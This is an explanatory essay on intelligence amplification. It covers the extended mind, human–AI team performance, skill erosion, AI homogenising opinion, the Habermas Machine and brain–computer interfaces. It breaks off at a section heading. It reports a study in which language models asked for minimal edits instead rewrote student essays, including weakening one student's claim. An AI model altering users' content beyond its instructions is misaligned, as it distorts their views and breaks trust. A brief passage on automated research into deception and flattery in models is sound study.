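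Otto's notebook contains what he once accepted, so in trusting it he trusts his earlier self. A chatbot's answers come mostly from someone else, and it composes them after the user asks, so the user can't have endorsed them in the past. Past endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure about, therefore matters most for AI. An assistant that finds a user's own notes is quite like the notebook, but one that forms an opinion for the user is not. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes the word "midtended" for cases in drawing and writing where a generative system helps form the person's intention, which a notebook never does.

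Clark himself is optimistic. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he said that outside information is part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and that people will soon get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. That is plausible for an assistant that stores and retrieves what its user knows, but less so for an agent that works alone for hours. Such an agent may make hundreds of decisions its user never sees, and those decisions cannot guide the user's actions as a belief would.

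Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further than Clark. They argue that designers should treat AI as a working part of the user's own cognition, and that making it safe means regulating the person and the AI together. One reason they give is that AI already influences thought before conscious deliberation begins, by filtering what people see and which options they consider. They also warn of "cognitive surrender", where people hand over their judgment without reflection.

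They concede that nobody has directly validated their framework, and it would be hard to do so with the measures they suggest. One is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's:

I(P; A) = H(P) − H(P | A)

Here H(P) is the uncertainty about what the person will decide, and H(P | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the AI's decisions are known. If the person copies the AI every time, no uncertainty remains and the measure reaches its maximum, so someone who had surrendered all judgment would score as perfectly coupled. Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. That would detect copying but wouldn't show whether the person's changes improved the result.

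### Coupling and the thinking pencil

The main objection to the extended mind is that a tool can be connected to a mind without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake of inferring that a connected thing is a part the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, the nerves that lead to a muscle constantly act on it but are not part of it.

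Adams and Aizawa think a process is cognitive because of its own nature. They propose that it must involve "non-derived content", meaning content that doesn't depend on social convention. The marks in Otto's notebook refer to 53rd Street only because people have agreed how to use such marks, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement.

In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to failures of communication. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he says it is almost unintelligible to ask whether a single part, such as a neuron or a pencil, is "cognitive". A neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it belongs to a system that does. The argument about Otto also requires his notebook to do the job of memory, not just to be coupled to him. Adams and Aizawa say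 that Clark's reasoning would make a rock part of a person's memory if the person always carried and trusted it, but the rock would hold no information for the person to act on.

Clark doesn't treat every connected store of information as part of a mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe building "Digital Andy", a language model that draws on 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. They concluded that the store of publications didn't make the model itself an extended cognitive system.

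Clark's reply answers the charge of fallacy, but it doesn't supply the account of cognition that Adams and Aizawa want. Part of their case is out of date, however. They argued that brains process information differently from electronic devices, citing as evidence that brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while the devices could not. Machines can now do all three. This weakens the objection that nothing outside the brain could be thinking, but it also makes it less clear whether the person or the AI is doing the thinking. A mathematician who works out a sum with a pencil clearly deserves the credit, but if she uses an AI that could have done the sum alone, the AI may deserve it instead. Comparing what the two achieve together with what the AI achieves by itself would show how much the person contributed.

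### Human–computer teams

Vinge proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and players soon held them. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that they drew 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, and Kasparov credited their skill in managing the machines.

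*Cyborg periods*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs are now so strong at chess and Go that a human partner adds almost nothing or makes the result worse. The post treats this as the last of three stages in the history of a field. In the first, people are stronger than machines, and in the second, teams of humans and AIs outperform either alone.

People can still learn from machines that outperform them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. According to Scientific American, the researchers rated each move with a Go program that simulated 10,000 ways the game could continue. This is enhancement in Erler and Müller's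 sense, because the players themselves got better, but they did not catch up with the programs.

Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, which most work lacks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates that work with a system in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone.

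| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, then, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better partner alone. The 2024 result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Margondai and colleagues report that the team beat both partners when the person was stronger (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that teams showed losses in making decisions and gains in creating content, and that the studies from 2022–23 showed no clear overall effect in either direction.

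In the last row of the table, a team that always used the stronger partner's answer would score zero, so a score below zero means the team did worse than that partner alone. Chance may explain a little of the loss, because the stronger partner is picked after the scores are in, and luck helps to decide who that is. In one medical study described by Margondai and colleagues, doctors with access to the model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. People can also rely on AI too much. Radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they were given wrong suggestions about mammograms that supposedly came from an AI.

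Some partnerships may still succeed despite these averages. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, which left them little basis for deciding when to overrule it. In studies that provided both AI explanations and feedback on the outcome, the pair tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better one alone.

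*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a contest to forecast the success of new ventures, combining the best human's predictions with those of the best AI model gave no improvement over the model alone. But the researchers combined the predictions only afterwards, so the human and the model had no chance to challenge each other's forecasts.

### Skill without the AI

Team scores don't measure what happens to a person's own abilities. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for relying on something outside the head to reduce mental effort. It usually improves performance on the immediate task but weakens memory and skill for whatever the person offloads.

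The best-known field evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of nineteen experienced doctors at centres that had introduced AI assistance. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The drop may not reflect lost skill, because the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

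The evidence about writing is even weaker. In a study of 54 people, 83 per cent of those who used a language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Critics have since published problems with the study's analysis, and a person who cannot quote an essay may still have learned from it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) argues on philosophical grounds, not from measurements, that generative AI could make students more passive by doing the mental work for them.

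Research on older technologies is somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Reviews of classroom research found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. However, students using a calculator still have to decide which calculation to do, whereas they can leave that decision to a language model.

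Aviation is a closer comparison. Automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If AI has the same effect, it will weaken the judgment that people are supposed to contribute to the team. They may not notice. In a 2025 trial, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved since then, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on people's own sense of whether AI amplifies them.

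### Two results from 2026

Most of these experiments tested short tasks, but some recent research involves experts working at the limit of human knowledge. In November 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds with no outside force. Alpöge works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Terence Tao discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The result shows that people working closely with AI can solve a major problem, and few of the pooled experiments could have tested that kind of collaboration. We don't know how much the people mattered, because nobody ran the same AI on the same problem without them.

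The other case comes closer to leaving people out. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the faults were measurable, so the agents could score each attempt and try again, as a chess program can. People had also chosen the faults and how to measure them.

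Both cases fit the stages in *Cyborg periods*. People may be becoming less useful in tasks that can be scored reliably, while still being useful for choosing problems and recognising promising approaches. But two cases can't establish that pattern, and neither included a comparison between the human–AI pair and the AI alone.

### Is the brain too slow to matter?

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee known online as roon argued that a slow biological brain adds nothing to fast machinery. By one measure, human behaviour conveys only about ten bits of information per second, and a machine that has to wait for a person at every step loses most of its speed. Suppose the machine could finish a job alone in one unit of time, but a fraction h of the job goes to a person who works s times more slowly. If the two take turns, the total time is:

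T = (1 − h) + h × s

If the person does one per cent of the job and is a thousand times slower than the machine, the pair takes about eleven times as long as the machine would alone. Building a faster machine barely helps, because the person accounts for almost all of the time. The pair is like Vinge's prisoner and the slow-thinking masters, except that the prisoner now has to ask the masters for help.

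The calculation leaves out quality. A person who spends an hour choosing the right problem could save the machine a month on the wrong one, and a slow check is worthwhile if a mistake would do serious harm. To justify a lasting place in the team, the person must keep contributing something the machine can't do as well alone. Margondai and colleagues divide human judgment into knowing what one wants and the ability to check the result. Machines may learn to check results better than people can. People would still have some authority over what they want, but someone who only states goals and receives results is more like a client than someone whose mind is amplified.

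*Cyborg periods* suggests that human–AI teams may lead for years before machines outperform them, and that in some fields machines may never do so. Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary. Chess suggests that roon is right about tasks with fixed rules and a clear measure of success. For other work, there is too little evidence to tell. If roon is right about all tasks, IA offers people no lasting way to keep up with machines unless it also changes the brain. Even if IA is easier than building a mind from nothing, as Vinge argues, that wouldn't guarantee people a lasting lead.

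Better experiments could settle much of this. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* include a measurement of the AI alone, and the published studies tend not to cover the newest models. In a fair test, experts would have time to learn to work with an AI, and researchers would then compare the team with the same AI alone, allowing both the same time and computing power. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, on open-ended problems as well as on tasks that are easy to score. If the team's advantage over the AI alone kept shrinking and then disappeared, that would support roon's view.

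Clark and Chalmers pointed out that when a person and an external tool work as one system, removing the tool makes the system perform worse, just as removing part of the brain would. The same test applies to the person. If a human-AI team works just as well after the person leaves, the person was not doing any of the thinking that mattered to the result.

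## Can groups with AI become more intelligent without merging?

Most of the experiments on human–AI teams tested one person with one machine. Vinge also hoped to make groups more intelligent, through office networks and discussion boards such as USENET. A group can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, without its members merging. AI could help by spreading information through the group faster. But it could also give everyone the same ideas, so that the group would gain little from having many members.

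### What makes one group better than another

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 40 three-person groups tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which they called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18 per cent. In tests of individuals, the first factor typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent.

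A group's c also predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results. Its final task was an architectural design problem, which another 63 people worked on individually. Among the people working alone, the more intelligent did better (a correlation of 0.33), but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict how well the group did (0.18).

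Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly (0.26) with social sensitivity, measured by asking members to judge emotions from pictures of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had a lower c (−0.41). Groups with more women had a higher c, largely because the women scored better on social sensitivity. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c. Only separate people need social sensitivity and turn-taking, because they have to share speaking time and can't read each other's minds.

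*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. How a group collaborated predicted the factor best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's make-up.

Critics think this research plays down individual intelligence. Three earlier meta-analyses had found an average correlation of 0.28 between the members' mean IQ and the group's performance. The first study by Woolley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between mean intelligence and c. With only 40 groups, the true value could lie anywhere from just below zero to almost 0.5, so the result is compatible with the earlier figure.

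Researchers also disagree about whether c is a single ability. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 22 studies and found support for a hierarchy with three factors, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning. A group might therefore remember well but reason badly. A high c score also doesn't show that a group outperforms its best member, because c compares groups with other groups.

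### How errors cancel

Estimating a number is the simplest task in which a group can beat all of its members. Suppose that the true value is 100 and that four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150. Their average guess is 105, which is closer than any of them came alone. A piece of algebra, sometimes called the diversity identity, explains why:

squared error of the average guess = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses

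The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. To derive the identity, we split each person's error into the difference between their guess and the group's mean and the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring the sum of these differences produces a cross term, which disappears when we average over the group because the guesses above the mean balance those below it. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, and rearranging gives the identity. In the example, 900 − 875 = 25.

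Since variance is never negative, the average guess can't have a larger squared error than the members have on average. If everyone makes the same guess, the variance is zero and the group does no better than any one member.

Now suppose that an AI suggests 120 and each person moves halfway towards it.

| | First guess | Squared error | Guess after AI advice | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
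| Person A | 70 | 900 | 95 | 25 |
| Person B | 90 | 100 | 105 | 25 |
| Person C | 110 | 100 | 115 | 225 |
| Person D | 150 | 2,500 | 135 | 1,225 |
| Average of the four | 105 | 900 | 112.5 | 375 |
| Variance of the guesses | | 875 | | 218.75 |
| Squared error of the average guess | | 25 | | 156.25 |

Three of the four people get closer to the truth, and the average individual error falls by more than half. Yet the group's error rises from 25 to 156.25, because the variance falls by more than the average individual error does. Someone who measured only individual accuracy would conclude that the AI had helped.

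The loss of variety only partly explains the damage. The group got worse because the AI's suggestion was too high by 20, when the group's average was too high by only 5. If the AI had suggested 105, the group's own average, the variance would still have fallen to 218.75, but the group's error would have stayed at 25. If it had suggested 90, the error would have fallen to 6.25, because the AI's mistake would have offset the group's. An AI like this is dangerous because its squared error of 400 is much worse than the group's 25 but better than the members' average of 900, so it makes sense for a typical member to listen to it.

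The example also depends on everyone using the same AI. If four AI advisers made unrelated mistakes, their errors would tend to cancel out, as people's do. So it matters whether AI makes people's ideas more alike, and whether different AI models make the same mistakes.

### Better stories, but less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some writers worked alone, others could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third group could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

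Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI were rated 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than stories by writers who worked alone, and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. The least creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. But the stories by writers with access to AI were also more like one another. Their similarity rose by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 100, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only about eight points, so the rise was around a tenth of the normal range. The stories were also about 5 per cent closer to the AI's ideas, so the writers had moved towards the suggestion, like the people in the numerical example.

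In the experiment, the average quality of the stories rose while their variety fell. It can't show a group's error rising, because a story has no correct value to measure error against. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants, also found that people working with generative AI produced less diverse ideas (Hedges' g = −0.86). Leaving out one extreme result reduced the effect to −0.66, which is still substantial.

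Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how the loss grows as more people adopt AI. They measure diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a fraction x of people use AI, then:

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + 2x(1 − x) × M + x² × A

H is the average difference between two works made without AI, A is the average difference between two made with it, and M is the average difference between one of each. As more people use AI, diversity can rise before it falls. Suppose, hypothetically, that H is 1, M is 1.1 and A is 0.8. If a quarter of people use AI, diversity rises to about 1.03, because their work differs from everyone else's by more than H on average. If everyone uses it, diversity falls to 0.8.

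Nguyen and colleagues asked people to write very short stories and to suggest scientific hypotheses, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Diversity fell most steeply when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the answers themselves, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Using five models and a range of personas also preserved variety in most cases, and diversity then sometimes peaked at partial adoption of AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) likewise concluded that the trade-off between creativity and diversity is not inevitable. However, Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing samples of work, whereas people outside the laboratory choose how to use AI, and copying takes the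 least effort.

### Do different models think alike?

If AI models gave independent advice, people could protect a group's variety by using different ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that this may not work. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and found that answers from different models were, on average, 71 to 82 per cent similar. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

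It is hard to tell from these percentages how serious the problem is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 11 per cent. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 70 to 72 per cent, about the bottom of the range reported for different models. Jiang and colleagues describe their comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

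Some convergence remains after this correction. Pairs of answers in the original data passed the 80 per cent mark two to three times as often as pairs known to express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and about four-fifths of the answers compared time to a river. People might choose the river at least as often, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, but nobody has properly tested this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but didn't use it because they suspected that AI had written most of the "human" answers.

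These studies measure whether models' answers sound alike. A group's accuracy depends on whether the models make the same errors, which the studies don't measure. Two models could describe time in the same words and still make unrelated mistakes about the price of wheat.

### Style, content and opinion

A group can lose variety in style without losing any information. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of an author's native language are fading from scientific abstracts, and that rewriting the abstracts with a language model weakens those traces further. Readers may regret this, but blander English doesn't change a chemist's results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but didn't change the core content.

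Other evidence suggests that AI changes the content too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. Heavy users wrote nearly 70 per cent more essays that took neither side. But the researchers didn't decide who would use the model heavily, and people without a firm opinion may have been more likely to let it write for them.

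A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before the release of ChatGPT, and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback that the students had received. The students made small changes that moved the essays in various directions. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models made larger changes, which moved the essays in a common direction. One model changed a student's claim that the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits into a more favourable one. Removing an objection in this way harms a group, since someone else might have needed to hear it.

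Conversation seems to affect opinions differently. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), most of the 4,088 American participants discussed policy proposals with one of six models for about ten minutes. About 44 per cent of this group said the conversation had changed their views. Yet the group's opinions became slightly more spread out, by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The change did not differ significantly from that in a control group who chatted about travel, so the policy conversations may not have widened the spread, but there is no sign that they narrowed it.

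Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction in both. But the polls also narrowed the spread of opinion, which the ten-minute AI conversations didn't do. Years of daily AI use might have a different effect.

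Whether groups with AI can become more intelligent without merging depends a great deal on whether the AI moves everyone towards the same views. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested one model built to favour following moral rules and another built to favour whatever has the best consequences. Each shifted its users towards its own outlook, and the shift towards rules made people more hostile to a set of proposed policies. A company that gave one such model to millions of people could make their moral views more alike, even if they never talked to one another.

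### AI that helps people agree

Losing variety has drawbacks, but a group that has to act together needs some agreement, and AI may help people reach it. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

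The system works with small groups, usually of five people. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose the leading statements. Members then rank those statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again.

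Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, though the mediators were participants with some training, not professionals. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side, rose by about eight percentage points across the three main sets of groups. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

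The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinion on some issues moved the same way across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that bias in the model caused these shifts.

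None of this shows that the groups became more intelligent. The Habermas Machine searches for statements that people will endorse, and it doesn't check facts. If the four guessers had used it to agree on 120, their answer would have been worse than their original average. A question of values, such as when people should be allowed to vote, may have no correct answer, and a statement that both sides can accept is an achievement. Many political questions mix facts and values, so a group might do best to collect independent judgments about the facts before it looks for common ground.

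*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection to the machine from Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. The machine also leaves out some of what people do in a discussion, because members never answer one another directly.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers whether an AI mediator could overcome a problem identified by the political scientist James Fishkin. Democracies want many people to take part, to have an equal say and to think carefully, but arrangements that achieve two of these tend to sacrifice the third. An AI mediator can read far more opinions than a human can, which would allow larger groups. However, *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still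 have to read and write throughout the discussion, so their attention would remain the limit. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but the representatives might agree without changing the mind of anyone they represented.

Attempts to put AI into live group discussions have had less success. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, and some people still took part much more than others. Participants preferred the discussions with AI, even though the facilitators measurably steered the outcome. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes the same pattern across recent studies and warns of an "illusion of inclusion", in which people may wrongly feel that AI has made a discussion fairer.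 Unequal participation is a concern because Woolley and colleagues found that groups with more equal turn-taking tended to perform better.

The most direct evidence that AI can help a group reason comes from a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of three had to choose the best candidate, but the members did not all know the candidate's strengths. An AI that assisted the whole group was best at bringing out this information. In half of those groups, at least two members gained access to all of the candidate's exceptional qualities. An AI that assisted members individually was better at turning limited knowledge into the right choice. With individual assistance, nearly every group chose correctly when the evidence available to even one member pointed to the best candidate. The AI made use of the differences between members, because each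 had something to tell the others.

### Is thinking alike a kind of merging?

If millions of people consult the same few models, their beliefs and moral views may become more alike. In Danaher and Petersen's terms, this would increase their rational unity only slightly, because they would share beliefs without deliberating together. Two strangers who accept the same advice from an AI about pensions share a belief without knowing that the other exists. A group that has voted for a common statement is closer to being a group agent, because it has a position it could act on. Its members still have separate experiences, and any of them can change their mind without changing anyone else's.

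People whose minds had merged would have access to the same thoughts and memories, not just similar ones like people who think alike. If two people know the same poem and one forgets a line, the other still remembers it. In a single mind, what one part learns or forgets can directly affect what the rest can do. An AI that gives two people the same advice influences what both believe, as a newspaper they both read would, but it doesn't connect one person's thoughts to the other's.

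One of the Habermas Machine experiments separates agreement from access to other people's views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had 372 people read and rate the opinions of the others in their group, with no mediation, and the groups' level of agreement did not change. The people who did come to agree had seen only the group statements, not what each member had written, so their views became more alike even though they learned less about one another's individual opinions. Reading someone's opinion is a very limited form of access, though, and a direct link between brains might have a stronger effect.

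People who already think alike would also have less reason to merge. Combining the four guesses helped because the guessers were wrong in different ways. Four people with the same knowledge and blind spots would gain little from combining, however fast their connection.

A harder case is a couple who keep all their plans and memories in one AI assistant and both rely on it as Otto relied on his notebook. If Clark and Chalmers are right, an entry both partners had endorsed would be part of both their minds. Changing it would change what each of them believed, so their minds would overlap rather than merely resemble each other, even if their brains were not connected. But the overlap would include only what the partners had put into the assistant. Neither could use it to feel the other's doubts about an entry or to find a thought the other had never recorded.

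## How closely can brains be linked today?

A direct link between two brains might let one person find a thought that the other had never recorded, which a shared AI assistant can't do. Engineers would build such a link from brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from a brain, write signals into it, or both. In late 2026 the best BCIs can turn a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text at about half the speed of ordinary speech. BCIs are much worse at putting information into a brain, so the direct links researchers have made between people are far slower than talking.

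### Reading and writing

Neurons, or brain cells, communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode inside the brain picks up spikes from the few neurons nearest to it. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, which avoids surgery but blends the activity of a huge number of neurons. With either method, a program called a decoder is used to infer what the person is trying to do. Engineers train the decoder to match patterns of brain activity to attempted actions by asking the person to attempt known movements or sentences.

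Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), uses an implant of this kind to speak. When he tries to say something, electrodes record from the part of his brain that controls speech, and a decoder estimates which sounds he is attempting. According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system then generates the 100 most likely sentences, ranks them with the help of a language model, and reads the top one aloud in a voice based on recordings of Harrell from before his illness. The language model fills in much of what is predictable about English, so the brain signals don't have to specify every letter.

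Even a short message requires a detailed recording. Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compares this to a police speed camera. A number plate takes only eight bits per character to report, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read it. Angle works at Paradromics, which makes implants with many electrodes, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but pointing tests support it. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people using a headset reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, against about 5 to 6 with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one user of an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink passed 10 bits per second within a week. The tests differed, so these figures don't show that the implant is better than a mouse, but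 it is clearly much faster than the headset.

Devices can also write signals to the brain. A small current through an implanted electrode makes nearby neurons fire. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) does something similar from outside the head, with a magnetic pulse that affects a much larger patch of brain.

### Speech implants in 2026

The first speech decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and had a 50-word vocabulary, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*. Two years later, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported much faster systems, but these got about one word in four wrong.

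| Speech implant | Words per minute | Share of words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| UCSF, 2023 | 78 | About 25% |
| UC Davis (Harrell), 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |

The Neuralink figures come from the company's post of 28 October 2026. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the study's lead investigator, Nader Pouratian, presented the data at that year's meeting of NEALS, a network of ALS researchers. One participant reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE* lists the trial as starting in October 2025 with six participants. The trial mainly measures harm from the device or the surgery over twelve months, and speech is a secondary outcome.

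Neuralink combined high speed with a fairly low error rate, which the 2023 systems did not. But 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the company hasn't said whether 75 words per minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. Free conversation is more varied and less predictable, so a decoder could do worse there.

Harrell's implant is slower but has a much longer record. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to 'speak' again* (2024) reports that it reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training. With 125,000 words, it reached 90.2 per cent after another 1.4 hours, and later 97.5 per cent. By June 2026 he had used it at home for 19 months, and 江流川 gives totals of more than 3,800 hours and 180,000 sentences. Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with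 99% accuracy* (2026) reports that Harrell works full time without researchers present. The totals average about one sentence every 76 seconds, so reliability probably matters more to him than top speed.

These implants read attempted speech, so they detect a thought only after the person has put it into words and begun trying to say them. A device that read earlier stages of thought would pick up much that the person didn't mean to say. The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that a word may be active in the brain because someone is reading it silently, suppressing it, or weighing it against other words. Researchers have already decoded some imagined language, so devices may need a lock on inner speech. If the user has to confirm each phrase before the device releases it, confirmation will limit the speed no matter how many electrodes there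 are.

### Why writing lags behind

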